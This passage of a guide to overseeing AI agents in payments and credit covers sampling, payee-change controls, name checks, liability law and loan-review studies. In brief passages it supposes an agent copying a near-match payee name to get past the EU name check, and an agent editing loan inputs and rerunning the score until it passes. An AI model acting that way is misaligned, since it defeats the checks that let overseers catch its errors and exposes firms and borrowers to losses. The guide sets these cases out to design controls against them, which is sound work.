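| Reconciliation of the bank statement with the firm's ledger | Missing entries and amounts that differ | A day to a month | Errors that the agent recorded the same way in both |
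| Complaints and supplier statements | Unpaid or underpaid invoices | 30 to 60 days | Overpayments that the supplier doesn't mention |
| Recorded losses | Fraud, and duplicates that the firm could not recover | Months, or longer for loans | Errors that nobody has traced, and costs that never appear as losses, such as wrongly refused borrowers |

These sources are cheap and do not depend on the agent, but they reveal some kinds of error more often than others. A supplier the agent has underpaid will complain, while one it has paid twice has less reason to. A firm that counted only complaints could conclude that its agent tends to underpay when it actually tends to overpay.

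Waiting for outsiders can also take much longer than the table suggests. TD Bank processed more than $300 million for one fraudulent investment scheme between 2018 and 2023. FinCEN found that the bank began reporting it only after law enforcement enquired in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. The bank reported nearly all the rest in 2024, more than six years after the activity began.

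Employees often notice problems earlier. Late in 2020, a TD branch manager warned regional managers that one laundering network's cash deposits were getting out of hand and that tellers were uncomfortable handling them. Internal reports that year had repeatedly listed the network's companies as outliers. The executive who received these reports did not read them carefully because she wrongly thought colleagues were getting them too. Each source of evidence therefore needs a named person who reads it and checks whether the firm's thresholds had flagged the payments in question.

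### Whether sampling is worth the staff time

Reviewers checking a sample would spend nearly all of that time on payments with nothing wrong. In the example, about 997 of 1,000 checks would find no error, and the firm may already have too few people to review its flagged payments.

Suppose each check takes 20 minutes, longer than an ordinary review because the checker goes back to original sources. At £30 an hour, 1,000 checks cost £10,000. If each hidden error costs the firm £2,000 after recoveries, the 300 errors cost £600,000. The sample pays for itself if it leads the firm to prevent five of these errors. Checking all 95,000 unflagged payments the same way would cost £950,000, which is more than the errors cost.

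Much of the benefit depends on whether the errors share a cause. If the sample leads the firm to the pro forma invoices, and these account for 120 of the 300 errors, fixing the agent saves £240,000 on the next 100,000 payments. If the 300 errors have nothing in common, the firm has no single fault to fix. It can still use the error rate from the sample to reset its thresholds, but it will probably save less.

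The firm can spread the checks out. If an agent makes 3,000 payments a day, checking 30 of them a day would build a sample of 1,000 in about seven weeks. At the error rate in the example, the checkers would find their first hidden error after about 11 working days on average. A supplier's complaint might take 45 days, if it came at all, and an agent that pays every pro forma invoice would keep paying them in the meantime.

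Sampling on this scale is not always worthwhile. If the 95,000 payments were £10 refunds, the 300 errors would cost at most £3,000, less than the £10,000 spent to measure them. A firm that makes only a few hundred payments a month can't sample 1,000 of them, but it could combine several months' samples, provided that the agent and its work had not changed much, or check all the larger payments. After several clean samples, a firm can check fewer payments each month, then return to the full number whenever the model, its tools or the mix of suppliers changes.

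The objection is strongest when reviewers have a backlog of flagged payments. In the example, 4% of flagged payments are wrong, compared with 0.32% of unflagged ones, so an hour spent on the queue usually stops more errors than an hour spent on the sample. But the firm can compare those rates only because someone checked unflagged payments. A firm with a backlog might reduce its sample for a month or two, but if it stops sampling altogether, it will no longer know whether its thresholds flag the right payments.

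## Overseeing AI in payments

AI agents can send money to the wrong place when they pay a company's suppliers, correct entries in a bank's ledger or buy a consumer's train tickets, but different people can stop them in each case. A company picks its own approvers and payment software. A bank that credits the wrong internal account can usually reverse the entry itself. A consumer has no finance department, and their bank often can't see what they told the agent to buy. The table shows which design fits each step.

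| Step | Company paying suppliers | Bank's own operations | Consumer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing payee details | Approval of every change, after a call to a known number | Approval of every change, confirmed with the other bank | Consumer approves each new payee in the bank's own app |
| Preparing | Agent works within preset limits | Agent drafts entries within preset limits | Agent searches and fills the basket |
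| Approving | Held exceptions, with individual approval of large payments | Held exceptions, with individual approval of manual corrections | Preset limits for familiar purchases, approval for unusual ones |
| Releasing | Fixed software with hard blocks, in timed batches | Fixed software with hard blocks on every ledger entry | A card or wallet with a spending cap |
| Reconciling | Daily matching to the bank statement, after-the-fact exceptions and sampling | Matching of balances throughout the day, with after-the-fact exceptions | An alert for each payment, so that the consumer can dispute it |

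In all three settings, the agent can have the most freedom when preparing payments, because a mistake in a draft causes no loss until the payment is sent. It should have the least freedom over payee details.

### Why payee changes need stricter control than repeat payments

Suppose the packaging supplier sends an invoice for £18,400 every month. After a false change to its bank details, every payment goes to a fraudster until the supplier complains. If that takes 45 days, the manufacturer may have lost two payments, or £36,800. Software that compares each invoice with the supplier record won't help, because the record now contains the fraudster's account.

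If the last 12 payments to a supplier went to the same account and the supplier never reported one missing, a thirteenth payment to that account is very probably going to the right place. It could still be a duplicate or the wrong amount, but ordinary software can check for both. Payee changes are also much rarer than payments, so a firm can check every change.

One risk that worries US banks, according to the law firm Hunton, is that an agent will change a transaction's beneficiary. The manufacturer's agent should be able to request a change but not make one. A person then phones the supplier, and software sends a notice to the supplier's old contact address so the real supplier can object.

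The firm should also hold the first payment to the new account, however long after the change it falls due. A rule that flags payments only for a month after a change would miss a fraudster who sends the false details in March and the invoice in May.

### How finality changes the choice

A payment is final once the payer can no longer cancel it or reclaim it through the payment system. The payer may still sue the recipient, but Citibank's claim over the Revlon payment took two years.

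Card payments give consumers the most protection after a purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing on US law by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer investigates and credits the customer, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. A dispute is therefore a good remedy when the seller is at fault, but a weaker one when the seller delivers exactly what the agent mistakenly ordered. Goodwin still expects some customers who regret a purchase to report it as a delivery problem.

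A wire is harder to recover. The sender may be able to cancel it in the minutes or hours before the recipient's bank accepts it, but after that generally needs that bank's cooperation, and often the recipient's. For US consumer wires, Orrick's *Managing Fraud Risk in Consumer Wires* (2025) says the sender's bank can probably avoid compensating a fraud victim if the payment order was legally "effective".

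An instant transfer is hard to recover and leaves almost no time to cancel. Euro instant transfers must arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, so an agent can send one at 3am on a Sunday, when no reviewer is working.

Card purchases within preset limits can often go through first and be reviewed afterwards. Wires and instant transfers need controls before release, and a firm without night staff should hold flagged instant payments until morning. When a payee's account details change, the firm could schedule the first payment to the new account as an ordinary transfer for the next day, since a supplier on 30-day terms loses nothing by the delay.

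The agent shouldn't choose the payment method, because that choice affects how easily its mistakes can be reversed. Six banks, including NatWest and ING, published principles for AI shopping in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks warned that some providers might favour payment methods with weaker safeguards.

### What the EU name check adds

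Since October 2025, EU Regulation 2024/886 has required banks in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer. The check is free and covers both ordinary and instant transfers. The bank tells the customer the result, and if the name nearly matches, it shows the account holder's real name. UK banks run a similar check called Confirmation of Payee.

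The result comes from the recipient's bank, so it does not depend on the agent, the invoice or the firm's supplier record. For the forged packaging invoice, the fraudster's account would probably be in another name, which the check would reveal. The check would miss an account that a fraudster opened in the supplier's name, and an invented supplier whose account matches its name. It also does not detect duplicates or wrong amounts.

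The check doesn't stop a customer from ignoring a mismatch and paying anyway. This is a particular weakness with an AI agent, which could try to complete its task by copying the name shown for a near match into the payment and trying again to get a full match. The firm should therefore send the first result to its approval software, which holds the payment for a person to review.

Businesses can opt out of the check for payments they submit in bulk. A firm whose agent prepares large batches should think hard before opting out, because it would lose the check on most of the agent's work. A bank that carries out the check properly is generally not liable if the customer then pays the wrong account.

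### An allocation for 10,000 supplier payments

Suppose the manufacturer's agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a month. The volumes and times below are invented, and a firm should replace them with its own figures after a month or two.

| Group | Number a month | Minutes each | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run within limits | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Held: first payment to a new or changed account | 80 | 6 | 8 |
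| Held: other flags, such as possible duplicates | 270 | 12 | 54 |
| Approved singly: £50,000 or more | 150 | 16 | 40 |
| Sampled from the 9,500 after they have run | 240 | 20 | 80 |
| Additions and changes to supplier records | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **202** |

The 9,500 payments go to established suppliers, are each below £50,000 and raise no flag, but they still count towards the firm's cumulative limits. The first payments to new accounts take only six minutes because someone has already phoned the supplier about the account.

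At £30 an hour, the 202 hours cost about £6,060. A four-minute check of all 10,000 payments would take 667 hours and cost £20,000, more than three times as much, and would leave no time to ring anyone.

Approving a £50,000 payment costs £8 here. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors and the firm would lose the whole amount to an uncaught error, the approval is worth its cost under the review-cost formula whenever more than about 1 in 4,400 such payments is wrong. Few firms could show that their error rate is lower than that.

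Sampling takes 40% of the hours and covers 720 payments in three months. If all of them are correct, and assuming the checkers miss nothing, the firm can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.42% of unflagged payments are wrong, or 40 a month. Halving the sample would save 40 hours a month but raise that limit to about 80 wrong payments a month. That may be worthwhile if a typical undetected error costs £50, but not if it costs £2,000.

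The total is little more than one full-time job, but the firm will probably need two people at the end of the month. The sampling can wait for a quieter week, since those payments have already been sent. The rest of the work takes 122 hours a month, and if two fifths of it falls in the last five working days, there will be about ten hours of work on each of those days.

The number of flags is the least predictable part of the budget. If a new invoice format doubles the 270 other flags, the firm needs another 54 hours that month. A firm that makes only 200 payments a month doesn't need this allocation, because it could spend ten minutes on every payment and finish in 33 hours.

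### A bank's own operations

Banks also move money on their own account when they settle with other banks, correct customers' balances and repair stuck payments. An AI agent could safely have much freedom in some of this work. Davidovic and Tourpe cite the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, on agents that manage a bank's liquidity and decide which payments to send first. If the payees and amounts are already fixed, such an agent controls only the timing. Preset limits, such as a minimum cash balance and a latest time for each payment, would guard against most of what could go wrong.

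Manual corrections are riskier because they often bypass the normal process. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, an error the Financial Times revealed in February 2025. The mistake was human, and nothing in the reports suggests that AI was involved.

The Edge Malaysia's *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account US$81 tril in 'near miss'* (2025) reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the entry both missed the $81 trillion error. The bank processed the entry the next day. A third employee noticed the error an hour and a half later, and Citigroup reversed the credit after several more hours. No money left the bank, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, and Citigroup reported a "near miss" to the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The Financial Times reported that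 the amount field on the entry screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete.

Reconciliation caught the error that maker-checker review had missed. The third employee had spotted a problem with the bank's account balances, according to Quartz, and so was looking at different evidence from the two people who had passed the entry. Citigroup credited its "detective controls", as RTTNews' *Citigroup Mistakenly Credits Customer $81 Trillion Before Reversing Error* (2025) notes.

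The ninety-minute response was fast enough only because the credit stayed inside the bank. A smaller error, such as a $28,000 credit, might have done more harm, because the gap in Citigroup's balances would have been much harder to notice and the customer could have spent the money.

A hard block, which compares every amount with a limit and costs almost nothing to run, would be a better safeguard against an error like this than a third approver. Three people missed the error in the Revlon payment, and a third approver here would look at the same screen as the first two. $81 trillion is more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so the bank could have set a limit far below it without ever stopping a genuine entry.

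Citigroup said that a payment of this size could not have gone out. If so, the bank had a block on outgoing payments but apparently none on the credits staff enter in the ledger. It needs both blocks, especially if an AI agent takes over the repair of stuck payments and can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone checks the balances.

A block at, say, $10 billion would not stop the $28,000 credit. Software has to compare each credit with its instruction and reject any that differ. If the bank occasionally has a genuine entry above the block, two senior people should approve it through a separate process, because an override button on the same screen would turn the hard block into a soft one.

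### A consumer's agent

A consumer gives the agent its instructions, approves what it does and usually notices the mistakes. Giving one person all three roles would be a conflict in a company, but it is reasonable when people are spending their own money. However, they will not want to approve everything, since they use the agent to save themselves the trouble.

The safest arrangement limits what the agent can access. Freshfields describes single-purpose card tokens with spending controls that the consumer sets, and "AI wallets" that the consumer fills in advance. An agent with £100 in its wallet and no power to top it up can lose at most £100 to a fraudster, while one with the password to a current account can lose the whole balance.

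For larger purchases, Goodwin recommends that the agent pause and ask the consumer to confirm when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new. These checks would miss some bad purchases. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a trip that meets all the customer's conditions but leaves an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. Limits on price or merchant would not flag that booking. A confirmation screen that showed the connection time would help, but Goodwin concedes that asking users to review terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive.

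Consumers seem cautious for now about letting AI agents buy things for them. In research reported by PYMNTS, half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay.

The consumer's bank has less information than the consumer for judging an agent's payment. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a bank has to confirm that the right person is behind the payment, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did. A correct password supports only the first of these, at best. The bank's fraud rules may also flag legitimate payments. Many treat a rapid series of payment requests as a sign of a stolen account, but Freshfields points out that a legitimate agent can produce the same pattern in seconds.

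### The October 2026 restrictions on outside agents

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI personal assistant. Soon afterward, several large US financial firms restricted customers' use of third-party AI agents. Hunton and The Paypers describe the restrictions.

| Firm | Restriction | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside customers' accounts, citing "rogue agents" | Read-only access to data through open banking services |
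| Bank of America | Said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had settled who is liable | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money, 10 to 20 times a week | Is building connections that share information but do not move money |
| Citigroup | Confirmed on 16 October that outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through certain open banking services |
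| Wells Fargo | Announced new terms from 24 November, under which customers use agents at their own risk | Agents may log in, but the bank can block particular tools |

An agent with read-only access can recommend a payment, but the customer has to log in and make it. Wells Fargo instead lets agents act but makes the customer responsible for what they do.

The banks say the restrictions are about safety and liability. An agent with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, and the bank can't tell the agent from the customer or keep a separate record of what the agent did. Hunton notes that this defeats the purpose of multi-factor authentication. Criminals are already using fake agents to steal credentials. According to The Paypers, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

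The rival explanation is that the banks are protecting cheap deposits. US current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3–5%. According to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited in The Paypers, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. Not every depositor will use an agent, so this is close to a worst case, but even a fraction of that cost would give the banks a strong motive. The banks themselves have raised the movement of deposits with regulators.

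The evidence doesn't settle the question. Little harm has been publicly reported. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. It also cites a source familiar with Morgan Stanley, which blocked outside agents too, who said the bank had not seen rogue agents in its systems. But a bank needn't wait for losses before it stops outside software from using its customers' passwords. The deposit explanation also fits Wells Fargo poorly, because the bank has a large base of low-cost deposits to lose but did not block agents outright.

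Both motives probably contributed, and the banks' next steps should show which matters more. Moving £1,000 from a customer's current account to a savings account in the same name elsewhere carries relatively little fraud risk, but the bank would lose the deposit. A bank concerned mainly with safety could eventually allow such transfers through a secure channel, with a low limit and a separate identity for each agent. American Banker reports that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority. If banks build such a channel for consumers but still exclude transfers to savings accounts elsewhere, it will look much more likely that they are protecting their deposits.

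Hunton expects a pending revision of the US federal open banking rule to help determine who can act as a consumer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

### Who bears the loss in US law

Suppose a customer gives an agent a standing instruction to buy printer ink as needed for no more than $50 a month, and the agent spends $400. In the United States, the result depends on how the agent paid.

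Regulation E applies if the agent used a debit card or a transfer from the customer's bank account. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer (BankersOnline, *Part 1005*). But it excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin concludes that the payment is presumed authorised even if the agent exceeded its instructions. The customer therefore bears the $400 loss and has to seek repayment from the agent's provider.

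Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers payments by an AI agent that overspends. The customer can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrive, and the merchant will usually bear that loss.

A company has less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A US company whose agent holds valid credentials should therefore assume that its own limits and approvals are its only protection.

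Banks have begun to specify in their contracts how they treat actions taken by a customer's AI agent. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 go further and make the customer responsible for everything the agent does. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank, PNC and Citizens made similar changes in November, and that Citibank's customers would bear the loss even if someone hacked the agent.

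That last claim may not hold up if challenged. Federal law prevents consumers from waiving their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. If a thief stole a customer's login from an agent's provider, the customer could argue that the thief's transfer was unauthorised because they had given the login only to the provider.

### Who bears the loss in the EU and UK

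Under EU and UK payment law, if a customer did not consent to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough. But customers bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their credentials, and a bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved AI agent is grossly negligent.

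Customers are better protected if the agent's provider is licensed to initiate payments through open banking. In that case, the bank refunds an unauthorised payment, then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was responsible.

Payment rules predate AI agents and do not settle whether a customer who agreed to spend £50 has consented to a £400 payment made by an agent with valid access. The bank never saw the £50 limit. For card payments, EU and UK law may still entitle the customer to a refund. A customer who authorised a payment without knowing the exact amount can claim one within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected.

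There is no guidance, but Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from the rules for scams in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Under those rules, the sending bank reimburses most consumer victims, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. This approach would work reasonably well when a fraudster deceives an AI agent, but badly when an agent buys overpriced ink, because there is no fraud and the receiving bank has done nothing wrong.

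### Whether the agent's provider should pay

At a US banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider decides when the agent stops to ask for confirmation, and it has a commercial reason to ask rarely, since frequent requests might annoy customers. If customers bear the losses, the provider saves little by adding a confirmation step. Making the provider pay would give it a reason to set sensible thresholds for confirmation.

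The main objection is that instructions are often vague. A customer who regrets a purchase can easily claim that the agent should have interpreted them differently, and a provider that paid every such claim would have to charge everyone more or ask for approval constantly. Goodwin expects these disputes to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Limits that ordinary software can check would prevent much of this argument. A provider could fairly bear the $350 that its agent spent above a written $50 limit, because a simple software check would have stopped the payment. A customer who asked only for "good value" ink would have a much weaker claim to reimbursement.

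## Overseeing AI in credit

A wrong payment usually shows up eventually on someone's bank statement, but a bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never learn of its mistake, because it can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. Credit decisions are also harder to check in advance. A payment reviewer can phone a supplier to confirm its account number, while a credit reviewer can't look up whether a borrower will repay and has to rely on a forecast that may take years to test.

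### From application to notice

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for £8,000 to buy a van, and a packaging company applies for £3 million to build a factory. An AI agent can help with both applications, but the bank should involve people differently in each.

| Step | £3 million business loan | £8,000 consumer loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering documents | Agent collects accounts and contracts, and an analyst checks the main figures against the originals | Agent collects bank statements and the credit file, and the applicant confirms the figures |
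| Score | One piece of evidence among several | Sorts applicants into clear approvals, borderline cases and clear refusals |
| Credit memo | Agent drafts it, and the credit officer reads the accounts first | Agent drafts a short summary of borderline cases |
| Decision | Credit officer outside the sales team decides every case | Software decides the clear cases, and an officer decides the borderline ones |
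| Notice | Officer writes the reasons for a refusal | Software states the factors that lowered the score, or the officer's reasons in a borderline case |

A bank makes few £3 million loans and can afford to study each one. If a default would lose it £1.2 million after recoveries, a £1,000 review of each loan pays for itself by preventing one such loss in 1,200 loans. An AI agent saves drafting time, and one regional bank cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal to 15 minutes, but the officer still needs just as long to read the accounts.

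For the van, suppose the bank earns £400 if the electrician repays and loses £4,000 after recoveries if he defaults. If p is his chance of default, the bank should lend when

400 × (1 − p) > 4,000 × p

which means when p is below about 9.1%. If the model puts p at 1% or 40%, an officer is unlikely to find anything that changes the decision. At 8% or 10%, a signed contract for next year's work might. The bank could therefore send applicants with a p between 7% and 12% to an officer and let software decide the rest.

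Loan refusals need a separate reviewer who took no part in the first decision and has the power to approve the loan. This reviewer should handle appeals and also check a random sample of the other refusals, because the bank would otherwise miss errors that nobody complains about.

### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans like the electrician's. The model sorts them into four groups, and the table gives the share of each group that would default if the bank lent to everyone. The numbers are invented. A real bank would know the default rates only for the groups it lends to.

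| Group | Applicants | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1% |
| B | 2,000 | 4% |
| C | 1,000 | 7% |
| D | 1,000 | 20% |

The bank then has to choose a cut-off.

| Groups approved | Default rate the bank sees | Good borrowers refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 3,650 | £2.14 million |
| A and B | 1.75% | 1,730 | £2.58 million |
| A, B and C | 2.3% | 800 | £2.68 million |

The strictest cut-off has the lowest default rate and the lowest profit. A credit manager whose report shows only defaults will conclude that each tightening worked. Even if the bank confirms that the model ranks people correctly, because group B defaults more often than group A, it could still be wrong to refuse group C.

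The gap also affects the next model, because the bank trains that model on the loans it made. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent combines a default score, an explanation of the score and extracts from the lending policy, and a person makes the final decision. Tiwari trained the scoring model on more than a million loans issued by the US platform Lending Club. The predicted default probabilities typically differed from the actual rates by 29 percentage points before Tiwari adjusted them, and by 6 afterwards. But the actual rates come only from people who got loans, so they can't show whether the predictions are right for people the lender turned away.

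A bank can try to estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers who look similar. This works only if the refused applicants don't differ in some way the data leaves out, which the bank can't check. Credit files that show a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid are better evidence, but the other loan may have had a different size or interest rate, and there is no such record for applicants whom every lender refused. The Joint Research Centre could score its bankers' refusals only because every applicant in its experiment had already played the loan game.

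### Second reviews and random approvals

In a second review, another officer looks at a refused application without seeing the first officer's reasons. This is a good way to find factual errors, such as an old debt belonging to someone with the same name. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 refusals under the middle cut-off would take 500 hours and cost £15,000 at £30 an hour. The main objection is that reviewing only refusals gives every applicant two chances. If each officer independently approves 10% of bad risks, 19% will get through. The bank can limit this by requiring the second officer to name a fact that the first decision got wrong or left out.

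A second officer can't tell whether the model is too harsh on group C as a whole. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the group, which is the credit version of below-threshold sampling. Suppose it approves 300 applicants and 21 default, or 7%. By the Wilson formula used earlier, the true default rate is probably between 4.6% and 10.5%, so the bank still can't be sure the rate is below the 9.1% break-even point. With 1,000 loans and 70 defaults, the range would narrow to 5.6% to 8.8%, and the bank could lower its cut-off with some confidence.

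The most serious objection to random approvals is that default harms the borrower as well as the bank. If the true default rate were 20%, the bank would lose about £144,000 on the 300 loans, and 60 people would have debts they couldn't pay. EU and UK rules also require lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay, so the bank can't randomly approve anyone who fails that assessment. It should start just below the cut-off, with a fixed budget, and stop early if too many borrowers fall behind. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but someone who repays £2,000 might not be able to repay £8,000.

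Without the experiment, the bank would refuse the whole group, including the 93% who would have repaid. The experiment gives some of them a loan, though it may also seem unfair for luck to decide who gets one.

### Lenders who could adjust the recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether human discretion improves on a credit model. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell on credit. Its neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time, and the system recommended a credit line. At the end of November 2018, a random half of 428 lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line, while the other half saw no change.

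The lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell by 13% more than the control group's. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little public information about. For private companies that had accounts, they did no better than the control group.

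Discretion made payment performance worse where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. The lenders may have accepted this risk to win business, since their total orders rose by 68% more than the control group's. A bank that gives its officers discretion should therefore ask whether they have information the model lacks, and whether they have another reason to approve credit.

"Default" here mostly meant that a customer was up to 30 days late, and two months is too short to show what eventually happened to the debts. The lenders were suppliers extending short-term, interest-free credit, so the 13% may not apply to bank loans. Costello also sat on the company's advisory board.

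### Loan officers who could not overrule the score

A bank might forbid overrides to avoid bad judgement by its loan officers. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank whose software rejected every consumer loan with a rating below a cut-off. Officers could not overrule the software, but they could change the applicant's details and run the score again. They ran it 442,255 times for 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010.

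In one case, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000, and the software rejected it. The officer lowered the debt figure to €10,000 and raised the monthly income figure slightly, and the application passed. The officer then tried a debt figure of €19,000, but the application failed. The officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Some reruns will have corrected honest mistakes, so Berg and colleagues compared default rates. Among loans that only just met the original cut-off, 7.09% defaulted within a year if the officer had run the score once or twice, and 12.15% if more often. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the extra runs moved to applications just below the new cut-off. Officers earned bonuses for loan volume, regardless of defaults, and the bank did not lower their targets when it made this change. The later journal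 version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Volume bonuses also cause problems where loan officers have more discretion. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that moved some officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Those officers originated 31% more loans, and default rates rose by 28%.

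An AI agent that can edit an application and rerun the score could keep changing the inputs until the application passes, as the European officers could, and it could try hundreds of combinations in a minute. The bank should take income and debts directly from the source where it can, store every run, and have a person review any application that passed only after its inputs were changed. The European bank stored every run in one risk system, but its risk managers rarely used that system.

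### Evidence from more recent systems

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. These results cast doubt on the common practice of sending the hardest cases to a person.

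A Chinese small-business lender offers a closer test, because its loan officers see the AI's advice before deciding. The AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also lent more, for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI advised.

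According to the study's introduction, the officers raised average profit, but according to its results section they lowered it. Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and an estimated 13,377 yuan on the AI's. The officers' terms did better on 52% of loans, but some large losses pulled down the average. The comparison leaves out applicants whom the officers refused. It also appears to count applicants whom the AI refused as if they had borrowed on the terms that the AI suggested in case an officer approved them. The comparison therefore can't show whether the lender needs its officers.

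The study is more useful for understanding when officers help. They added more value when their notes recorded information that the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, worked at peak hours or handled borrowers with several other loans. In July 2024, the lender began explicitly judging officers on loan quality as well as quantity. The change reduced the harm from conflicts of interest but worsened the effects of fatigue and distrust of the AI.

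Together with Costello and colleagues' results, this suggests that a bank should send a case to an officer when the model lacks important information, not just because the case is complicated. An electrician with one year of accounts and a signed contract is a good candidate for review, but an applicant with nine credit cards probably isn't, since the model can weigh nine repayment records better than a tired officer can.

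What the screen shows evaluators also matters. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. The experiment varied how much information they saw and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but the benefit did not simply grow as people disagreed more. Evaluators disagreed at the right times when the algorithm contradicted itself, as it would if it recommended refusal while listing mostly favourable facts. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that showing the reasons barely changed how often people disagreed but made their overrides more accurate. The collaboration also reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* similarly found that evaluators at an Asian microloan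 company did best with both plentiful information and machine explanations.

None of these studies tested an agent that writes a credit memo. A fluent memo might hide the contradictions that helped the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study, so a bank should show officers the factors behind the score as well as the agent's account of them.

### What the law requires of a human reviewer

At many lenders, the person who signs off the AI's credit decisions lacks the time, information or power to change them. Their approval does not satisfy EU or UK law, and does not help the lender comply with US law.

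Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, such as a loan refusal. A lender can still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

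In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores almost every time. The ruling concerned an outside agency, but a bank that always follows its own model is likely to face a similar argument. Having a person nominally approve the decision doesn't take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If that person also handles appeals, the applicant doesn't get the human intervention that the law requires.

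The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with a more permissive rule. Lenders may automate most significant decisions if they tell applicants and let them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, a firm must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An officer who approves 400 recommended refusals in an afternoon is hardly meaningfully involved in any of them, and the bank would do better to treat those decisions as automated and provide the safeguards.

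**EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26.** The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does. A customer-service agent can become high-risk if the bank makes it part of credit decisions. The high-risk category covers assessments of individuals, including the electrician, but not of the packaging company.

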